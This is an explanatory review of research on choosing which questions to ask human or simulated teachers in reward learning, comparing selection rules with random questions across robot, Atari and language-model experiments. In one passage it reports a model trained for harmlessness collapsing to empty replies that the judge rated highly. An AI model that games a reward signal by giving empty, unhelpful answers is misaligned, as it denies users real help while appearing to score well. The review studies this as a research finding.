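Schulze and Evans explain why two standard methods of exploration fail when an agent incurs a penalty each time it asks to see a reward. Optimistic agents assume that uncertain rewards are as high as they could plausibly be. Agents that use *Thompson sampling* draw one plausible environment at random from their beliefs and plan for that one. Both act as if they already knew their environment, so they have no reason to accept a penalty for information and never ask.

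An alternative is for the program to simulate many possible futures before each step. In some of them, it accepts a penalty to see a reward and then acts on what it saw. The program then makes the choice that led to the best results on average. With enough simulations, this method approaches the best possible strategy.

BAMCP, an existing version of this method, hardly ever asked. After the first few steps of each simulation, it used a simple learner to pick actions, and that learner trained only on rewards the agent had observed by asking in the real environment. At the start there were none, so the learner made no use of the rewards it saw in a simulation, and asking looked like a waste. The agent therefore didn't ask, and the learner never improved, which Schulze and Evans call a "vicious circle". Their version, BAMCP++, also trains the learner on the rewards it sees within each simulation.

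BAMCP and BAMCP++ were both tested on a choice between two options that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.8, with 0.5 subtracted from the total for each answer. Over 30 rounds, always taking the better option earns about 9 more than guessing, while three answers subtract 1.5. BAMCP still almost never asked and did little better than chance. BAMCP++ came close to the best possible result whenever there were more than 15 rounds. With 12 rounds, asking was still the best strategy, but BAMCP++ often failed to find it. Asking is worthwhile in so short a game only if the agent makes no mistakes afterwards, and it avoids mistakes in few of the simulated futures.

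On 25 random tasks with five states and three actions, BAMCP++ earned an average of 60.2. A simple rule that takes a penalty to see each action's reward the first few times the action comes up earned 55.7. On four tasks with a single fork, BAMCP++ did better than the simple rule over 30 episodes, though by only 0.1 on one of them. Over 50 episodes, the simple rule did better on all four, by 42.9 to 32.9 on the largest. There were more possible futures over 50 episodes, but BAMCP++ still ran 200,000 simulations per step. The simple rule also had more time to benefit from the answers it had requested indiscriminately.

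These tasks have at most ten states. A robot that learns from video has far too many possible futures for this kind of search.

### Separating the policies that may be best

Larger tasks need a substitute for the value of information that takes less computation. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates one with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot has four moves and doesn't know how much the person likes any of the four foods on the map. Only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and miss the pear, and they differ only in whether the robot collects the apple or the corn. The robot can therefore find the better route by asking two questions, while learning every reward would take four.

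Information Directed Reward Learning, or IDRL, finds such questions in three steps:

1. It draws several reward functions from its current beliefs and trains a policy for each. These are the *candidate policies*, any of which might be the best.
2. It finds the two candidates $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question whose answer would reveal most about that difference:

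$$q^* = \arg\max_q\; I\bigl(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\; y\bigr)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, applied to the difference in return instead of the whole reward function. A policy's return is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by how often the policy visits it, so states that both policies visit equally often cancel out of the difference. If the robot's estimate of each food's reward has a variance of 1, the difference between the two routes has a variance of 2. Asking about the apple halves this variance, and asking about the cherry leaves it unchanged.

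The choice of candidates is essential. Of the three routes from earlier, the difference between B and C is the most uncertain, so if C were a candidate, the robot would ask about that difference. But C is never the best route under any reward function the robot considers possible, so the first step leaves C out.

IDRL can still ask a poor question, because it measures how uncertain the difference is, not how much the robot would gain by resolving that uncertainty. If we add a route D that is worth 6 with probability 0.05 and −40 otherwise, D is the best route in 3% of the possible cases, so it will occasionally become a candidate. The robot will then ask about D because its value has a large variance, although the answer is worth only 0.05, compared with 1.2 for an answer about B.

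Lindner and colleagues tested the method with simulated teachers. In one test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the teacher rated 20 clips. The table shows the *regret*, how far the robot's return fell short of that of an agent trained on the true reward.

| Rule for choosing questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
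| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing the most informative questions about the reward was no better than choosing at random, but IDRL reduced the regret by about 80% or more. IDRL first asked about clips near the start of the corridor and moved farther along as the robot improved, so its reward model was more accurate where it affected the robot's behaviour, though not necessarily overall. The test suited this approach because the candidate clips came from the whole corridor and many were irrelevant early in training.

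IDRL's advantage was smaller in other tests. In a driving simulator, it only slightly outperformed the rule of picking the questions most informative about the reward. On eight standard control tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster than random selection on average, but did worse on some, including a running robot called HalfCheetah. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of this variation came from which clips were available to ask about.

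IDRL also takes more computation than the simpler rules. The corridor tests took about 40 hours instead of two or three, and the standard tasks took about 80 hours instead of 20. This may be worthwhile if people's time costs more than computing time.

A reward model that has learned only what one task requires may be of little use in another. If somebody moved a wall and brought the pear within reach, the food-collecting robot would have learned nothing about the pear's reward. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing questions that lead to good policies across a range of environments.

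### Uncertain and promising behaviour

An approach that takes even less computation is to add a behaviour's uncertainty to its expected value. For the three routes, the expected value plus one standard deviation is 5 for A, 7.1 for B and 0 for C, so this approach selects B, as the value of information does.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, apply this idea both to what the agent does and to what it asks. Their agent trains several models each of the reward, the effects of its actions, and long-term value. Before each step, it simulates many sequences of actions and scores each by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty in all three kinds of model. This leads it to try behaviour that might turn out to be good, which gives it better clips to ask about. Once it has used up its questions, it stops exploring this way.

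To choose questions, the learner ranks pairs of clips from all its past behaviour by

$$\bar p + \sigma$$

where $\bar p$ is the average predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the models' predictions. Nabail and colleagues intend this to favour pairs with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. But $\bar p$ measures how clearly the first clip beats the second, not how good either one is. Two excellent clips get 0.5, while a mediocre clip paired with a terrible one gets nearly 1. A pair to which every model gives 0.99 scores 0.99, more than a pair on which three models predict 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05, which scores 0.87. The formula can thus prefer a question whose answer the models already agree on, and swapping the two clips changes the score.

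The method nevertheless did well in tests. A simulated robot arm learned ten tasks, such as opening a door or using a hammer, with 500 to 10,000 simulated answers per task. Averaged over training, it succeeded 76.1% of the time. Removing the rule for choosing questions reduced this to 69.3%, and removing the uncertainty bonuses as well reduced it to 62.6%. Two earlier methods that did not plan ahead reached 60.8% and 61.6%. On several harder tasks, the rule also beat choosing questions by disagreement or by entropy.

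Nabail and colleagues didn't test the rule without any of the planning bonuses, so its benefit may depend on them. Much of that benefit came from a single task, sweeping an object into a hole, where the success rate rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, though results varied widely between runs. When the agent had to learn from camera images, it did no better than the version without bonuses on a walking task and did worse than the earlier methods on a running task.

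Cercola and colleagues combine promise and uncertainty for language models. Their learner first picks a strong reply by drawing one plausible reward function from its beliefs and taking the reply that scores highest. It then needs a rival for the comparison, or *duel*. One score, $S_{\text{spar}}$, favours other strong replies, and another, $S_{\text{var}}$, favours replies for which the result of the duel is most uncertain. After putting both on the same scale, the learner picks the rival with the highest

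$$\alpha\,S_{\text{spar}} + (1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{var}}$$

Asking a person to compare two strong replies can change which one the learner considers best. The comparison with the most uncertain outcome may include a reply that nobody would choose, but it can correct the reward model where it has little data.

Cercola and colleagues tested this on a small language model with 70 million weights, using another reward model in place of a person. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 59.7% of preferences correctly with an equal mix of the two scores, against 56.1% when the learner chose replies at random. Uncertain duels alone gave 59.6% and strong duels alone 59.3%, so the mix hardly mattered. After 3,500 comparisons, strong duels alone did best, with 63.5% against 54.9% for random choice. They suggest that exploration becomes less useful once the reward model is fairly accurate.

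The larger test was run only once, and random choice did slightly worse in it than with fewer comparisons, so chance may account for part of the difference. Cercola and colleagues also measured only the reward model's accuracy. The method is supposed to improve the agent's choices, so it would be more relevant to test whether the language model gave better replies.

### Questions that a wrong belief hides

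All these methods calculate what an answer is worth from the learner's current beliefs. Suppose route C is really worth 20, but the robot is certain that it is worth either 0 or −10. Asking about C is then the most valuable question, but the robot will calculate that it is worth nothing, and it will never take C and find out. IDRL won't help, because C never becomes a candidate. A rule based on uncertainty would ask about C first, and a random question would have a one in three chance of being about C.

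Asking about C can be worthwhile even if the robot thinks C is unlikely to be good. If it gave C a 1% chance of being worth 20, asking would be worth $0.01 \times 15 = 0.15$ for a single trip and 15 over 100 trips. For a robot that will make many more trips, even unlikely possibilities can be worth asking about, as long as it gives them some probability.

Small ensembles represent unlikely possibilities badly. A learner that treats three reward models as equally likely can't express a 1% chance. Either none of the models gives C a high reward and the question appears worthless, or one does and the learner acts as if the chance were one in three.

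## Chosen against random questions in games and simulated robots

Random selection doesn't use the learner's beliefs, so a mistaken belief can't stop it from asking a question. It also doesn't need an ensemble of reward models, distances between clips, or retraining between questions.

Saving computation can matter as much as saving answers. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one of their Atari runs used about $25 of computing, while 5,000 answers took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A rule that halved the number of answers would save $18, but it would lose money if it raised the cost of computing by more than about 70%. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further already had diminishing returns. Saving answers is worth more when the people answering are paid more.

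Random questions are also a fair sample of the behaviour they come from. If a reward model correctly predicts the answers to 90 out of 100 random questions that it has not trained on, it is probably right about 84% to 96% of all such pairs. The same test with chosen questions measures accuracy only on the kind of pair that the rule selects, and a rule based on uncertainty selects the hardest ones. Training mostly on unusual pairs may also make the model worse at predicting ordinary ones.

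Random questions can be drawn from all of the agent's behaviour or only part of it. Hu and colleagues beat two methods based on disagreement by drawing random questions from only the agent's latest trajectories. Most comparisons use a weaker form of random selection that draws from everything the agent has done.

### The 2017 ablation

An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Christiano and colleagues ran several on their own system, using a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The teacher gave 700 answers per run on the robot tasks and 5,500 on the Atari games. The results are averages over five runs for each robot task and three for each game.

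Two of the ablations concern the choice of questions. In the first, the learner kept its three reward models but picked questions at random. In the second, it trained only one reward model and also had to pick at random, because measuring disagreement requires more than one model. Comparing the full system with the first ablation shows what choosing by disagreement adds, and comparing the two ablations shows what an ensemble adds when questions are picked at random.

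Choosing questions by disagreement helped on some tasks, made no clear difference on others, and did worse than random selection on the rest. Christiano and colleagues published the results as learning curves and acknowledged that the method sometimes did worse, but they did not discuss the curves task by task or investigate what the tasks where it did worse had in common.

Some of these mixed results could be luck, especially on Atari. If choosing questions made no difference, all three runs with one rule would still beat all three with the other one time in ten. The chance of this happening in at least one of seven games is about 52%. Five runs per rule are more informative, because the chance that all five with one rule beat all five with the other is less than 1% on any one task and about 6% for at least one of eight tasks.

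The timing of the questions had a more consistent effect than the choice among them. On the robot tasks, the learner normally asked a quarter of its questions before training and spread the rest over the run. In another ablation, it asked all its questions at the start, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, for example, they kept up endless volleys. The Atari agents in this test had 5,000 answers instead of 5,500, but that difference is probably too small to explain the result.

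In 2018, Borja Ibarz and several of the same researchers published a follow-up on Atari games. Clarke points out that they dropped the disagreement rule and drew clips uniformly at random.

### Seven possible explanations

In a 2019 master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Clarke tried to find out why choosing by disagreement had worked so unevenly, testing seven explanations on two small tasks with a simulated teacher. In each round, the learner drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it would ask about, as in the 2017 study, and then trained an agent from scratch.

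| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model keeps training on old answers instead of starting afresh | CartPole with and without fresh starts, 20 runs each | Fresh starts helped chosen and random questions alike |
| The learner picks too many questions at once | CartPole with batches of 1 (6 runs) and 10 (20 runs) | Batches of 10 needed more answers |
| The score is a poor one | Four scores on CartPole, 20 runs each | None differed significantly from random |
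| The method of estimating uncertainty is a poor one | Ensemble and dropout on CartPole, 20 runs each | Neither differed significantly from random |
| Uncertainty estimates are poor in general | CartPole with copies of one pair in the pool, 20 runs | Copies hurt random selection but not BALD |
| The task is too easy | Gridworld without lava, one run | BALD did no better than random |
| Informative clips are too rare | Gridworld with lava, three runs | Choosing clearly beat random |

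In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The simulated teacher preferred clips in which the pole did not fall and the cart stayed on its track. Clarke counted how many answers the learner needed before its agent reached the standard passing score.

The four scores were BALD, entropy, the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions, and the *variation ratio*, which is one minus the probability of the likelier answer. In the first experiment, none was significantly better than random selection. Clarke then made the learner retrain its reward model from scratch and pick one question at a time. Performance improved, but chosen questions still showed no clear advantage over random ones. Switching from an ensemble to dropout made no significant difference either. These results count against the suggestion that the 2017 rule failed only because its measure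 of uncertainty was crude.

Another possible explanation for the mixed results is that questions picked in the same batch overlap. Christiano and colleagues had asked up to 500 questions at a time. BALD needed fewer answers when it picked questions one at a time than when it picked ten at once, which supports this explanation, though the comparison is a little uneven because Clarke ran the single-question version only six times. Overlap also doesn't fully explain the mixed results, because BALD still failed to beat random selection on CartPole when it picked questions one at a time.

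### Too few answers for good estimates

By the later experiments, the learner could solve CartPole with about 30 answers. Part of this improvement came from tuning the agent. Clarke had also begun testing each agent several times during training instead of once at the end, which gave it more chances to pass. The answer counts therefore can't be compared across experiments, but the rules within each experiment were tested under the same conditions.

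Thirty answers may be too few for the uncertainty estimates to become useful. In the image-classification experiment that Clarke cites, BALD needed about 50 examples to outperform random selection. If the same is true here, a learner that gets only 30 answers would finish before choosing its questions helped.

Two checks on the estimates gave conflicting evidence. In the test that added 50 copies of one pair to each pool of 50, BALD's estimates were good enough for it to detect a question whose answer it already had.

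The second check compared the average mutual information of the pairs in the two kinds of pool. Clarke expected the average to be lower with copies, since one answer should settle half the pool, but it was higher (0.16 compared with 0.06). Clarke read this as evidence that the estimates were poor. It is weak evidence, because a high score for the copied pair counts about fifty times in the average until the learner asks about that pair.

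The easy version of the second task gave a similar result. BALD did no better than random questions, though Clarke ran this experiment only once. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid, earns 1 for reaching a goal, and succeeds if its average score over 100 attempts is above 0.95. With the goal in a fixed place and no hazards, 17% of the clips from an agent that moved at random reached the goal. About 28% of random pairs would then contain one clip that reached it and one that did not, so random questions identify the goal quickly.

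### The gridworld with lava

Clarke then placed a square of lava, with a reward of −1, close to the goal. When the agent moved at random, about 95% of clips now earned no reward, 4% ended in the lava and 1% reached the goal. If the learner picks two of these clips at random, there is about a 90% chance that they tie and only a 2% chance that exactly one of them reached the goal.

Fifty random questions would include, on average, one pair of that kind. A pool of 500 candidates would include about ten, so a rule that can recognise them has about ten to choose from instead of one. These figures apply to the start of training, before the agent learns to reach the goal more often.

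BALD and the standard deviation both needed clearly fewer answers than random selection. Picking ten questions at once again made BALD worse. The variation ratio did significantly worse than the standard deviation, which Clarke found surprising. One likely reason is that the variation ratio is highest when the model predicts even odds, which is the correct prediction for a tie. A learner using it could keep asking about pairs of clips in which nothing happened. Entropy has the same weakness, but Clarke did not test it on this task.

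These rankings rest on only three runs, and chance may have had a large effect. Random selection did worse with an ensemble than with a single reward model, although averaging several models should do little harm. Besides adding lava, Clarke shortened the clips to a single step for this experiment, which makes clips that reach the goal rarer. The experiment supports the idea that choosing clips helps when informative ones are scarce, but it doesn't show how much of the scarcity came from the harder task rather than the shorter clips.

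### When choosing should help

Clarke draws three conclusions from these results:

1. If the learner needs only a few answers, choosing is unlikely to help, because uncertainty estimates are poor at that stage.
2. If it needs many answers but the agent hardly ever produces informative behaviour, choosing won't help either, because the pool contains almost nothing worth choosing. Random selection is also likely to fail in this case.
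3. If it needs many answers and some informative clips do reach the pool, choosing should beat random selection.

The racing game Enduro illustrates the second case. An agent that explores at random almost never overtakes another car, so a simulated teacher that rewards only overtaking gives it little useful feedback. The human contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study avoided this problem by favouring any progress towards passing a car.

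The first conclusion is too broad if it covers every way of choosing questions. In Lindner and colleagues' corridor test, IDRL easily beat random selection with only 20 answers, although choosing questions for information about the whole reward did not. Choosing questions may therefore help even with few answers, if the learner asks about the right quantity and can estimate its uncertainty well.

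Clarke's results also concern neural networks that learn the reward from raw observations. Clarke chose this setting because active learning had already worked in a driving simulator where the reward was a weighted sum of five hand-picked features. A learner can track its uncertainty well over five weights, but a neural network has thousands or millions, and a handful of answers leaves most combinations of them untested.

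These conclusions are hard to use in advance because nobody knows how many answers a new task will need. A learner could start with random questions and look at the answers. If nearly all of them are ties, as they would be in the gridworld with lava, the pool may contain few informative clips, in which case choosing questions might help, or none at all. The learner would have to examine more of its recorded behaviour, or explore further, to tell which.

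### Simulated teachers with human faults

A simulated teacher that never errs gives an unrealistic picture of how well people would teach. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues therefore defined six teachers, five of which have one departure from perfect answering each:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it is right 73% of the time when the totals differ by 1 and 99% when they differ by 5 |
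| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the difference |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips have too little reward |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The thresholds for "too little" and "close" rise as the agent improves. Suppose the agent earns an average of 500 over a 1,000-step episode. A 50-step clip then earns 25 on average, and both thresholds are 10% of that, or 2.5. Skip does not compare two clips if both earn less than 2.5, and Equal reports a tie if their totals differ by less than 2.5.

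The Myopic teacher multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 once for every step that follows it in the clip. The last ten steps of a 50-step clip therefore carry about 65% of the total weight, and the first step carries almost none. If a robot stumbles early in a clip and then walks well, the stumble will hardly count.

Lee and colleagues used these teachers on two walking robots and two tasks with a robot arm. Their main agent was PEBBLE, which stores all its past behaviour and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes. They scored each agent's return as a share of what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with the true reward. They averaged the middle half of ten runs to limit the influence of unusually good or bad ones.

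Agents did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc, whose answers can be wrong. On difficult tasks such as the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, possibly because Oracle must choose a winner even when two clips differ trivially, and the reward model then learns to treat them as clearly different.

### Six rules on a four-legged robot

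Lee and colleagues then compared six rules for choosing questions, with a budget of 1,000 or 2,000 answers. The rules were random selection, disagreement, entropy, coverage, and two mixtures of uncertainty and coverage. Disagreement and entropy did better than the other four. Coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to compute.

This is stronger evidence for choosing questions than the 2017 ablation, because each rule had ten runs. It also fits Clarke's third conclusion. The robot needed hundreds of answers or more, which gave the uncertainty estimates time to improve. Its reward also changed with almost every movement, so informative clips were common.

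When the learner chose questions by uncertainty, it received more ties from the Equal teacher, yet its agents earned higher returns than with the other rules. Ties may have been more informative here than in the gridworld, where most gave the learner almost no information. A typical tie in the gridworld was between two clips of the agent moving from one empty square to another. On the walking robot, a tie may be between two quite different movements that earn about the same reward. If the reward model was uncertain which was better, the tie corrects it by showing that they are nearly equal.

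But the comparison of rules covers only one of the four tasks, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the effects of such design choices depend on the task. All four tasks gave the agent a reward that changes often and exact measurements instead of camera images. Lee and colleagues left images and rare rewards to future work, though most real tasks have at least one of these. The random rule also drew from all of PEBBLE's stored behaviour, so the test didn't include the stronger version of random selection that Hu and colleagues later used.

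Lee and colleagues also varied when the learner asked its questions. On one schedule it asked the same number each time, on another it started with twice as many and gradually asked fewer, and on a third it started with half as many and gradually asked more. In most tasks, neither uneven schedule brought a large gain. Asking everything at the start had failed in 2017, so together the results suggest that a learner needs to keep asking during training, but that the exact schedule matters much less.

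Disagreement remained a common choice in research on robot learning. Lee and colleagues used it for every agent in their main benchmark, including their tests with faulty teachers, so those results don't show how random questions would have performed. Both Hu and colleagues and Nabail and colleagues later tested their own rules against disagreement.

### A smaller gain in 2026

A more recent test found a smaller benefit from choosing questions over asking random ones. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents for several teachers who want different things. In one task, a simulated robot runs for two teachers, one who prefers speed and one who prefers to save energy. The system learns a separate reward model for each teacher and trains six policies that strike different balances between them.

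The system normally asks random questions. In an ablation on the running robot, Adikari and colleagues instead drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and picked those whose answers had the highest entropy. Over five runs, this consistently outperformed random selection for both teachers, but only modestly. They kept random selection as the default because it achieved most of the same return without a candidate pool or uncertainty estimates.

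Clip length had a larger effect. With 300 questions per teacher, Adikari and colleagues compared clips of 1, 35 and 50 steps. Agents trained on shorter clips improved faster at first but levelled off after about 200,000 training steps. Agents trained on 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving. Adikari and colleagues conclude that the amount of behaviour in each question matters much more than which clips the learner picks.

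That conclusion depends on counting questions instead of the time it takes to answer them. The teacher sees 30,000 steps in 300 comparisons of 50-step clips, but only 600 in 300 comparisons of one-step clips. A simulated teacher judges both instantly. Christiano and colleagues found that people took a while to understand very short clips, and that beyond a certain length their judging time rose roughly in proportion to the length. Lengthening clips is therefore a clear improvement only up to the point where people start to need noticeably more time.

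Two features of the experiment may have limited the benefit of choosing questions by entropy. First, all the questions came from behaviour that the robot had recorded while exploring, before it began training on the learned rewards. The learner could therefore use entropy to find uncertain pairs in the old recordings, but not in the robot's current behaviour. Second, the task didn't need many answers. The default was 3,900 per teacher, but in another ablation 260 per teacher were enough for adequate policies, which left little room for better questions to help.

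The system also did well despite asking only about early behaviour. On the running robot, its agents stayed within about 10% of agents trained on the teachers' true rewards, whereas asking all the questions at the start had failed in 2017. One difference is that the 2017 agents moved at random when the learner recorded their clips, while this robot had sought out unfamiliar states. Varied early behaviour may therefore replace some later questions, at least on a task where the robot can discover most kinds of movement by exploring.

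In the same year, Nabail and colleagues' rule had a larger average benefit on robot-arm tasks, though much of it came from one task. Their agent kept exploring while it still had questions to ask, so the rule had better clips to choose from than old recordings would have provided.

### What simulated answers and few runs leave open

The comparisons by Christiano and colleagues, Clarke, Lee and colleagues, and Adikari and colleagues all used simulated answers. The 2017 and 2026 papers also trained agents on answers from real people, but neither used those answers to compare chosen questions with random ones. In the 2026 paper, the people were the researchers themselves, who answered 200 questions each.

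Using human answers instead of simulated ones can change the results by more than choosing the questions does. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was a four-legged robot, which learned significantly better from human answers because people were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. On most Atari games, human answers did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often matched the results of 40% fewer simulated answers. Each result with human answers comes from a single run.

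People also answer less regularly than a simulation, in which every answer arrives on time. The contractors worked at uneven rates, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that this concentrated many answers on a narrow range of behaviour. A rule that picks the best questions at each moment would lose some of its advantage if most of the answers arrived in one burst.

Testing with a perfect teacher probably makes entropy-based rules look better than they would with a person. These rules choose pairs for which the model predicts even odds, and many such pairs are close in true reward. Oracle always picks the better clip, even if it is better by only 0.01, while a person would have to guess. Stoc is more realistic because it errs most on close pairs. But its errors are independent, whereas a person who misunderstands one clip is likely to misunderstand similar ones.

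Small numbers of runs make modest gains hard to detect. Suppose an agent's return typically varies by 20% from run to run, and choosing well raises it by 10%. With five runs per rule, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 13%, so the gain would usually go undetected. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 63 runs per rule. In these studies, a finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with either a useful gain or a small loss. Even on CartPole, one of the simplest tasks in reinforcement learning, Clarke had to average 40 runs to reduce the error in the first experiment.

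## Chosen against random questions in training language models

When a language model is being trained, a person usually judges a prompt with two candidate replies, or one step in the solution to a maths problem. The model can generate any number of replies to a prompt, whereas a robot that has never reached its goal can't supply a clip of reaching it. Thirty replies to one prompt make 435 pairs, so 60,000 prompts with thirty replies each give about 26 million possible questions. The learner can choose which prompts to ask about, which two replies to compare, or both.

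This supply gives a good selection rule more questions to choose from, but it also makes random questions more informative. In Clarke's gridworld with lava, about nine in ten random pairs were ties. But two replies to the same prompt are both complete attempts at the task, so comparing them usually teaches the model something.

### Direct preference optimisation

Many of the experiments use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from a common training goal, which is to raise the expected reward while paying a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. A number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. As Liu and colleagues show, the best policy $\pi$ for this goal determines the reward of each reply $y$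 to a prompt $x$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when a person compares two replies. The rest is the *implicit reward*, which depends only on how much more likely training has made the reply. DPO puts the difference between two implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model until it predicts people's answers.

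Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made reply A 20 times as likely as before and reply B half as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 3.0 and −0.7, so the implicit rewards differ by 0.37, and the model predicts a probability of 0.59 that a person will prefer A. Before training, every implicit reward is zero, so a rule that ranks pairs by the gap in implicit reward ranks them all equally.

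### Two early rules

In 2024, William Muldrew and colleagues proposed choosing DPO comparisons by two scores. One was the entropy of the model's replies, which is high when the model could answer a prompt in many ways. The other was the gap in implicit reward between two replies, which measures how certain the model is about which is better. Later papers use this gap in opposite ways. *CoAct* (2026) describes a version that selects the pairs with the smallest gaps, while a 2026 test of a similar rule, described below, used the pairs with the largest.

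Hunter Lightman and colleagues had chosen questions differently in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which people marked each step of a maths solution as right or wrong. These people mostly saw *convincing wrong solutions*, which the current reward model rated highly although the final answer was incorrect. Because the correct final answers were known in advance, the high rating showed that the reward model had made a mistake, and the person only had to find the faulty step. Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing solutions in this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random, although a larger reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels for that comparison. The method needs prompts with checkable answers. For other prompts, such as requests for advice, the learner has to rely on its own estimates.

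### The case for random questions

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared chosen and random questions while training models with DPO. At each step, the current model wrote several replies to each prompt, and the learner selected pairs of replies for labelling. One version picked pairs at random. The other kept the prompts with the highest entropy, then took the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Both versions had the same number of labels.

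The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples for each. The four models being trained had 1.7 to 7 billion weights. Other models supplied all the labels: a weak reward model called DeBERTa, a strong one called Skywork, a safety-focused one called Beaver, and three sizes of GPT-5. Oh et al. measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's, and whether the trained model still did well on seven standard benchmarks.

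The published results cover 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs per selection rule in each. Random questions gave the higher average win rate in 17 combinations and chosen questions in 10. If the two rules were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in four. But with GPT-5 models as judges, random questions were ahead in all six combinations. The largest model in the study won 53% to 58% of comparisons with its starting version after training on random questions, and 49% to 52% after training on chosen ones.

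The clearest exception was Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With random questions, its average benchmark accuracy fell by about 10 points under the Beaver judge and 12 under DeBERTa, but with chosen questions it changed by less than half a point. Some of these losses came from the model collapsing completely. In one example with Beaver, the average reply shrank from 206 characters to none, while the win rate rose above 70%. An empty reply is harmless, and the judge evidently rated it highly.

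Choosing questions didn't reliably prevent collapses. On general instruction following with Skywork as judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average with either rule. With DeBERTa as judge, a Llama model lost 9 points with chosen questions and gained 1 with random ones. Since each average comes from three runs, one collapse can produce a loss of this size. The results for Gemma-2B on harmlessness therefore justify investigating whether choosing questions prevents collapses, but they aren't strong evidence that it does.

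Choosing questions also lengthened each cycle of collecting labels and updating the model from 9 seconds to 181. This is a serious drawback when another model supplies the labels almost for free, but less so when people supply them. If processor time costs $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost 14 cents, which a person paid $15 an hour earns in about 34 seconds. A rule that saved one or two human judgments per cycle could cover this cost, but these results contain no evidence that the rule saved any.

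Oh and colleagues call their rule uncertainty-based, but it uses uncertainty only to select prompts. Among the replies to those prompts, it selects the pair the model is most certain about. A label that confirms the model's prediction barely changes the model, so the rule may have used many of its labels on distinctions the model had already learned.

Oh and colleagues also tested only this way of choosing questions and did not try rules based on diversity. They leave open whether models with 70 billion or more weights would behave the same way.

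### The case for choosing large differences in quality

The strongest evidence for choosing questions comes from *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). Thirty language models from 12 families each wrote a reply to every prompt. A set of small networks on top of one shared model predicted each reply's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction. For each prompt in a batch, the learner picked two replies and obtained a label. It then retrained the networks and moved on to the next batch. Every prompt received one question, so the learner did not choose among prompts.

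The invented example below shows how the rules differ. The lower and upper bounds are one unit of uncertainty below and above the predicted reward.

| Reply | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.4 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

- *InfoMax* picks the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities. That pair is C and D, for which the probability that a person prefers C could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.97.
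- *Double Thompson sampling* makes two random draws of the rewards from the learner's beliefs and takes the best reply in each. It usually compares A with B, the two strongest replies.
- *DeltaUCB*, one of two new rules, picks the pair with the largest gap that the bounds allow. That pair is A and D, with a gap of 4.6.
- *Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS), the other new rule, takes the best reply in one random draw and the worst in another. It also tends to compare A with D, but varies its choice more.

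Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from the same prompts. They then used each dataset to train an 8-billion-weight language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The language model started at an average of 0.506 over four benchmarks, and the reward model started at 0.290 on a benchmark that tests how well reward models recognise good replies. The table shows how much each dataset added to these scores.

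| Rule for choosing replies | Replies to score per prompt | Gain for the language model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all replies (MaxMin) | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| A large and a small Qwen model (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

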